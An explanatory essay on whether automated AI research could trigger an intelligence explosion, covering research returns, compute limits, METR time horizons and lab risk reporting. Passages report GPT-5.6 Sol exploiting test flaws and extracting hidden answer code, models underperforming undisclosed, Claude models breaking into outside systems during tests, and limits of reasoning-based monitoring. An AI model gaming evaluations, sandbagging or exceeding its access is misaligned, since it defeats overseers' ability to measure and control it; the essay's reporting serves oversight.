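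While researchers were making this progress, the compute available for their experiments was also growing rapidly. Estimates based on past progress therefore attribute some of compute's contribution to labor. In a software-only loop, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips does not.

Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's 2024 spending to calculate how much this could matter. That spending included $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. After allowing for staff equity and other costs, they put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly match its share of the contribution to research. On that assumption, doubling both compute and labor doubles the research effort, but doubling labor alone multiplies it by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. With fixed compute, r falls to a third of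 its former value, which puts all of their central estimates between about 0.4 and 0.6.

They also estimated r without counting papers, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, combined research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software improved about threefold. That gives an r of 0.96 before the correction for fixed compute and 0.32 after it.

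These figures use the older, threefold estimate of software progress. Using the tenfold rate from Ho's review for Epoch AI roughly doubles r in the formula for steady growth, because log 10 is about twice log 3. The table applies both rates to Ho and Whitfill's two methods for language models.

| How research effort is measured | r if software improves 3-fold a year | r if software improves 10-fold a year |
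|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Published papers, with compute fixed | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute, with compute fixed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Switching between two reasonable measures of research effort is enough to move the result across the threshold. Ho acknowledges that the figures in the right-hand column may also be too high, because progress may have been slower before the recent work on the later stages of training.

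Growing compute may also inflate estimates of r through larger training runs. If part of the measured software progress came from training the transformer at larger scale, attributing that part to research overstates how productive research is. Ho knows of no model of the loop that explicitly accounts for this, so the size of the error is unknown. It would be smaller if most software progress came from better data. In that case, AIs doing the research might keep the loop going by writing better practice tasks for their successors.

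Chan and colleagues list several reasons why r could be higher than estimated. Most studies leave out the later stages of training and the tools developers build around a model. AI researchers might also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, or find methods that need less compute. Each is possible, but none has been quantified in a way that would let it be compared with the threefold reduction.

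### How close today's AI comes

The value of r describes what would happen after full automation. Nine economists, including Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, studied the present situation in a July 2026 paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked when AI's help becomes strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider such acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Citing the paper, they write that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

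It's hard to say how close that is. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe their numerical estimates as very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which is the central link in the loop. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, and AI getting better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". That supports the claim that an explosion could happen, but doesn't give a probability for it.

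Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The shortfall in Ho and Whitfill's work is much smaller. Even after the correction for fixed compute, the central estimates from published papers would need to rise only 1.6- to 2.5-fold to reach the threshold. The two shortfalls are only roughly comparable, because Naam's is in AI's present contribution and Ho and Whitfill's is in r. Even if AI contributes far too little today to sustain the loop, r could still be above 1 once AI did all the research.

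Differences in vocabulary make the disagreement look worse than it is. Many people call the loop "recursive self-improvement". METR notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or for AI that needs no people. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it even for cases where people still do almost all the work. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) surveyed the terms writers have used since Good's 1965 paper and found that most appeared only once.

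Recursive self-improvement has begun by the loosest definition, since Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic defines it more strictly, as an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people. "We are not there yet", Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in the company's June essay. Four months later, Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun.

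Ho leans against a software-driven explosion, mainly because compute would probably limit progress, but does not rule one out. Ho is confident that progress would speed up if AI took over the research, but gives only about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. That much progress would take five years at Ho's estimate of the current rate.

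## How chips, experiments and time limit or feed the acceleration

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually can't tell whether it will work without testing it. Someone has to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare them, and that takes chips. Running the AI systems that come up with ideas also takes chips, as does training the next model. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these uses, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of compute for any of these uses, or of human labor for the tasks AI can't do, as a reason the software loop might weaken.

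The standard equation for the loop includes only labor. Ho and Whitfill corrected it for fixed compute, which cut r to a third, but they still assumed that more labor can always make up for missing compute, though less and less efficiently. If it can't, fixed compute limits how fast research can go.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

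Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research, L is research labor and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is above zero, enough labor can fully replace compute. If it is below zero, the scarcer input limits progress. At zero the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the version behind Ho and Whitfill's correction.

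Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. Set today's compute, labor and pace all to 1, and keep compute fixed. As labor grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

So unlimited AI labor, however clever, would speed up progress at most 32-fold. The table applies the same formula to other values of ρ and to smaller increases in labor.

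| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about twofold and 100-fold. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of a little under sixfold.

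The ceiling also depends on the weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute and ρ at −0.2, it drops from 32 to 7.6. But compute grows, and in this formula the ceiling rises in proportion to it. Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

A ceiling of this kind limits how fast progress can go but not how soon the acceleration starts, so it does little to ensure warning. At 32 times today's pace, what now takes a year would take about eleven days, and even at six times it would take only two months. The acceleration would probably fade under such a ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after the pace stopped rising.

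### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Washing-machine factories are a poor guide to AI labs, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute can replace staff from the labs' own behavior. They gathered 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift toward compute would suggest that it can replace staff.

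The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ), so a σ above 1 means there is no ceiling. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

For the second estimate, they assumed that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. They therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, dividing its research compute by the compute in its largest training runs. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. This time σ came out at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

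If σ is above 1, a software-driven explosion depends on the returns to research, as in the standard model. If it is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. The labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong". The staff figures also include employees who aren't researchers.

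Forethought had answered the general objection a few months earlier. More efficient software lets the same number of chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. Researchers might also learn to predict the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones. And if experiments near the size of the largest training runs were essential, progress should already have slowed, because for ten years those runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer such experiments.

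That last argument is weaker than it looks. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the measured progress came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, growing training runs could have kept the measured rate high even while researchers were making fewer new discoveries.

Forethought's doubts about the formula itself are better supported. Economists usually fit it to data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if its median researchers were all as good as its best one. Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly slow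 the early stages of an intelligence explosion. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Ho's estimate of 15% for a similar event is near the low end of that range.

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, also sees the crux as whether the important improvements show up in small models or only in large ones. Most of the transformer's advantage did not show up in small tests, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Settling the question will take more data, they say, and most of that data is inside the companies.

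### Two slower loops

AI could also ease the shortage of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips then run more and better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories, and mine and transport the materials.

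| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5, or 10^14 with all the sun's energy |

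Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop has the best odds because it depends less on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, if they have the materials. Chip research has also been productive in the past, with computing power per dollar doubling about five times for each doubling of research inputs.

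The software loop will probably start first, since the work is entirely digital and the labs can collect their own training data. The two chip loops would then add to it. More and better chips allow more experiments, and better software makes each new chip more useful. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then more slowly, and progress picks up again later as the chip loops get going. In another, the software loop never accelerates by itself. Progress from all three loops together starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, but eventually AI's effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

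These possibilities would give very different amounts of warning. A software burst could happen inside one company's existing data centers. The chip loops need the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the last one needs construction sites that anyone can photograph from the air. If an explosion had to wait for new factories, people would probably have years to see it coming. But they couldn't tell from the construction how capable the software would be when the factories opened.

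### Loops that are too weak alone

The software and chip loops can sustain each other even if neither can sustain itself. To use invented numbers, suppose a 1% improvement in software leads, a round later, to another 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to another 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. Separately, the gains in each loop shrink from 1% to 0.7% to 0.49% and so on. Together, a 1% improvement in each leads to 1.1% in each, then 1.21%, and the gains keep growing.

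Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when growth becomes explosive in a network of industries where research in one makes research in others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find, so no single industry has to meet this condition by itself. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists express the condition in terms of money, saying that growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar in output.

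In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation models a simplified economy, and the date depends on those trends continuing and on how much progress in each sector speeds up the others, which is hard to measure.

Evidence that r is below 1 for software is less reassuring than it seems, because AI could also be speeding up chip design and earning money for more data centers. But an explosion that relies on the wider economy would affect investment, output and chip production well before its last stage, and those changes could serve as warning.

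### The tasks AI cannot yet do

Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure whether it is advancing that fast in AI research. He starts by noting, as Ho and Whitfill did, that the standard model wrongly treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one.

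Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and tracks two things. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks, so it rises when AI does them better or with less compute. An explosion needs both to improve quickly, and the slower one limits its speed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do hold research back, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor is spread over more and more tasks.

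When AI labor is unlimited, the most that research can speed up is:

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how far researchers can make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. At σ = 0 they can't, so automating 90% of tasks gives at most a tenfold speedup, as in the simple arithmetic for partly automated research. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold.

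An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both AI's efficiency and the speed limit that human tasks impose. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is close to 1 because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. If it were about 6% lower, it would be at the threshold of 1.

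Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that remains for people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software.

He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. The draws reflect only the spread of published estimates, so this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency's return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

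The capability estimate may be too generous. It assumes that a task's length determines its difficulty, and that METR's tasks resemble research. It implies that the share of work left to people should fall by about 65% in five months. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that needed more than high-level supervision fell by about 25% between March and August, from 99% to 74%. Putting that slower rate into the formula gives a capability return of just under 1. Anthropic's figures are weak evidence because they cover one company over five months and use a somewhat different measure, but they reflect the share of research work left to people more directly than a set of test tasks does.

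Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and this makes an explosion look more likely than it is. He leaves out AI with better research judgment than any person too, which has the opposite effect.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even with every task automated and plenty of chips, some work has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them, and then repeat the process.

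AI research has the same problem in two forms. A training run is a long chain of calculations in which later ones need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten any of them. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can use one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

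Better tools can raise these limits. AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the switch from human to AI researchers might bring a large one-time gain. Later progress depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, progress settles at a faster but steady rate. Economists have barely studied which of these outcomes is most likely. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

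### How long one round takes

The standard model uses continuous equations, which assume that each improvement instantly helps to produce the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the model's results depend heavily on this assumption. Real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone 30 meters from a speaker picks up its own sound, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short to notice. In AI, a step can take months.

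Ord calls the length of one round of AI improving AI the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and there can be no vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve goes straight up), however large the gain from each round. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum.

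A true mathematical singularity requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum is finite. This happens if each generation takes half as long as the last, like the shrinking doublings that Aaronson described. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the gain per generation can be tiny, as long as the gains add up without limit.

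Growth can still be extraordinarily fast without a singularity. Even in a continuous model, consider:

dA/dt = A log A

If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so A eventually grows faster than any exponential. The solution is A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. From a start of 2, with time in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four, but it is finite at every date. With dA/dt = A² and the same start, A would reach infinity in six months. The first equation could apply if each of A researchers became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number. In a continuous model, this is a narrow special case. When each round takes a fixed time, however, a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

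The standard model's explosive example, with r at 1.39, shows how much the delay matters. The table compares the original version with two in which improvements help the research only when a new model is ready, which happens every month in one version and every three months in the other.

| Time since full automation | No delay | One-month rounds | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
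| 12 months | 13-fold | 8-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 months | 1,900-fold | 67-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 months | past the singularity | 14,000-fold | 109-fold |
| 30 months | | | 2,000-fold |

With three-month rounds, the software takes about a year longer to improve 2,000-fold. This slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it, and the last part is still abrupt. After two and a half years, the next two rounds would multiply the gain by about 170.

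A major training run takes about three months today, and Chan and colleagues say it can take longer. They also say there is no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow progress. A company could keep improving an existing model through further training instead of starting afresh, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability in a shorter run. Changes to the software around a model can take seconds, though Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He thinks each kind of improvement loop has some minimum time per cycle.

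If so, progress during an explosion would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, then settle into very fast exponential growth once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit of hardware, data or intelligence. Those limits might be far above human ability, or the process might stall early. Faster progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that a tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

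If each round of improvement takes several months, a company would have repeated chances to test each new model and stop. Outsiders would not have the same chances, because labs use new models internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Measuring growth for a while also cannot confirm or rule out a singularity, since the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in that pattern, the curve never reaches infinity, even though the early months look as if it will. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later stage that rewards checkable answers.

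## What measurements could give warning

METR's time horizon expresses AI ability as hours of human work. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant in the real world, and hours of human work are easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which quotes the remark, argues that people read too much into METR's chart.

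### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt many of them, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. If a task has no usable times, a researcher estimates its length. The AI model being tested then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

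Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR gives a formula that simplifies to:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon is h, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half. Solving for t gives the task length for any other success rate:

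t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 70 minutes. The same curve implies that it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks.

Performing better can also shorten a model's measured horizon, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and those failures flatten the curve. METR calculated that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes.

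Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following estimates from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
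| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6's time horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% reliability but shorter at 80%, so which model is ahead depends on how reliable it has to be.

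A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of an employee's work. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt and about a third on none.

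### The trend and the end of the scale

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (about 4.3 months), which is about sevenfold growth a year.

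Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length.

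The newest published fit is almost the same, at 129 days (interval 104 to 158), but it does not include the best current models. When Metavert read METR's page, the latest update listed there was from May. In that update, METR added Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the tasks take a person that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. If the trend has continued since April, the best models now have a horizon of about 60 hours, twice the length of the longest task.

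Cheating also makes models harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

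Because the growth is exponential, even large errors in the horizon correspond to fairly small errors in time. At 129 days per doubling, a twofold error in the horizon shifts the date by about four months. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to about 19 months. That much uncertainty hardly affects whether powerful AI looks decades away, but it matters a great deal to someone waiting for the horizon to reach a particular level before acting.

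### How tests fail as alarms

METR can extend its scale by adding longer tasks, but these take time to write and check, and models improve in the meantime. It released an expanded set in January 2026, but wrote in its February progress report that this set was already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it.

Companies have the same problem with their own tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated too, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond that level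 it is.

One of the main ways to catch a misbehaving model is to read its written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that this was likely to work that spring, because the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. One group of researchers measured the time horizon of models that are not allowed to write out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the group predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, and reports that it had nearly saturated these tests as well. Anyone relying on the group's forecast would have expected several more years of warning.

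A low score can also result from a poor test setup, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, though the effect isn't always so large. When METR moved its original tests to different software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. But nobody knows how much better a model could do until someone builds a better setup, which may happen after release. Models can also underperform without disclosing it, which makes a low score weaker evidence that an ability is missing.

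High scores can also prompt a warning too early. METR found that AI does much worse when people judge its work as a whole than when a program checks it. In METR's spring tests of companies' internal models, agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment. A warning based on programming tests alone could therefore come well before AI can run a research program.

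Asking the people who work with the models avoids some of these problems but adds others. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own productivity. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

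### What companies see first

Outsiders mostly test models that are already on sale, but companies use their strongest systems internally first. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

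METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, cited by Metavert, estimates the gap between public and internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for the report. In February and March 2026, the best public models had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, while METR thought the best internal ones were probably at 3 to 4 hours. At the current doubling time, the internal models were four to six months ahead. METR is very uncertain about both figures, but a gap of that size would matter a lot if AI research began to accelerate.

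Evaluators who get access to a company's private data may not be able to publish what they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

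Companies can also miss signs in their own data. After searching about 141,000 records of security tests, Anthropic disclosed in July three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident. That incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million records, found nothing else as severe.

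### Capability thresholds

The largest developers have safety frameworks that name capability levels at which they are supposed to add protections or stop. These thresholds are the closest thing the industry has to a formal alarm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign of this is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another is that new generations of models take a fifth as long to produce as in 2024, for several months in a row. A company could confirm the second sign only after the acceleration had lasted for months.

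METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical level. But METR's own time-horizon test had given no usable result, so it relied on other scores that OpenAI provided and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable for one model, but the long-term trend can't help much in detecting a break from it.

According to the introduction of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the threshold was crossed without the company and METR agreeing that it had been. METR published this view on November 5, 113 days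 (most of a doubling time) after the date the report covered.

A separate METR review looked at misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the company's safeguards or training were good. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

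If the risk is called low mainly because models have limited ability, that conclusion depends on tests of ability, and many of those tests are now too easy for the best models. Anthropic's report lists related limitations, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

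### Reporting what happens inside the labs

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research and development, many of which describe how a company works instead of how its models score. For example, if AI is replacing researchers, a growing share of spending should go to compute instead of salaries, and a growing share of that compute to running AI internally. Time-tracking software could show whether researchers spend their days writing code or checking what AI wrote. Companies could also list what AI systems may do without human approval and count the defects that get past review.

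Each metric is ambiguous by itself. For example, compute's share of spending could rise just because chips become more expensive or training runs get longer. So Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If a company uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while the defect rate in AI-generated work rises, that should worry people more than either change alone.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so one proposal is for governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Good candidates for this reporting include how companies divide their compute, how they use AI in major decisions, and any incidents in which AI tried to sabotage research or hide misbehavior. Outsiders can already estimate the number of researchers and roughly how companies use their compute.

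*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that metrics like these are lagging proxies, which show how much research AI has already automated, and that it is hard to decide what level is too risky. Anthropic has reported several such figures, including the share of code that Claude writes, but has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits. If no levels are set, a company can keep publishing rising figures without having to change anything.

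The law requires companies to report little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But it does not require them to report how much of their research AI does or how fast their software is improving. Chan and colleagues conclude in their September paper on the intelligence explosion that existing mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

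They want governments to consider standardized reports from AI companies to governments and independent auditors. These would cover the share of research contributions that come from AI, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and how companies decide when to use a new model more widely internally. They would also cover how research spending is split among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. The spending figures would improve estimates of r, which Ho and Whitfill had to base partly on a rough breakdown of one company's spending. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and publish evidence on internal incidents, on whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and on how much automation speeds up capability growth.

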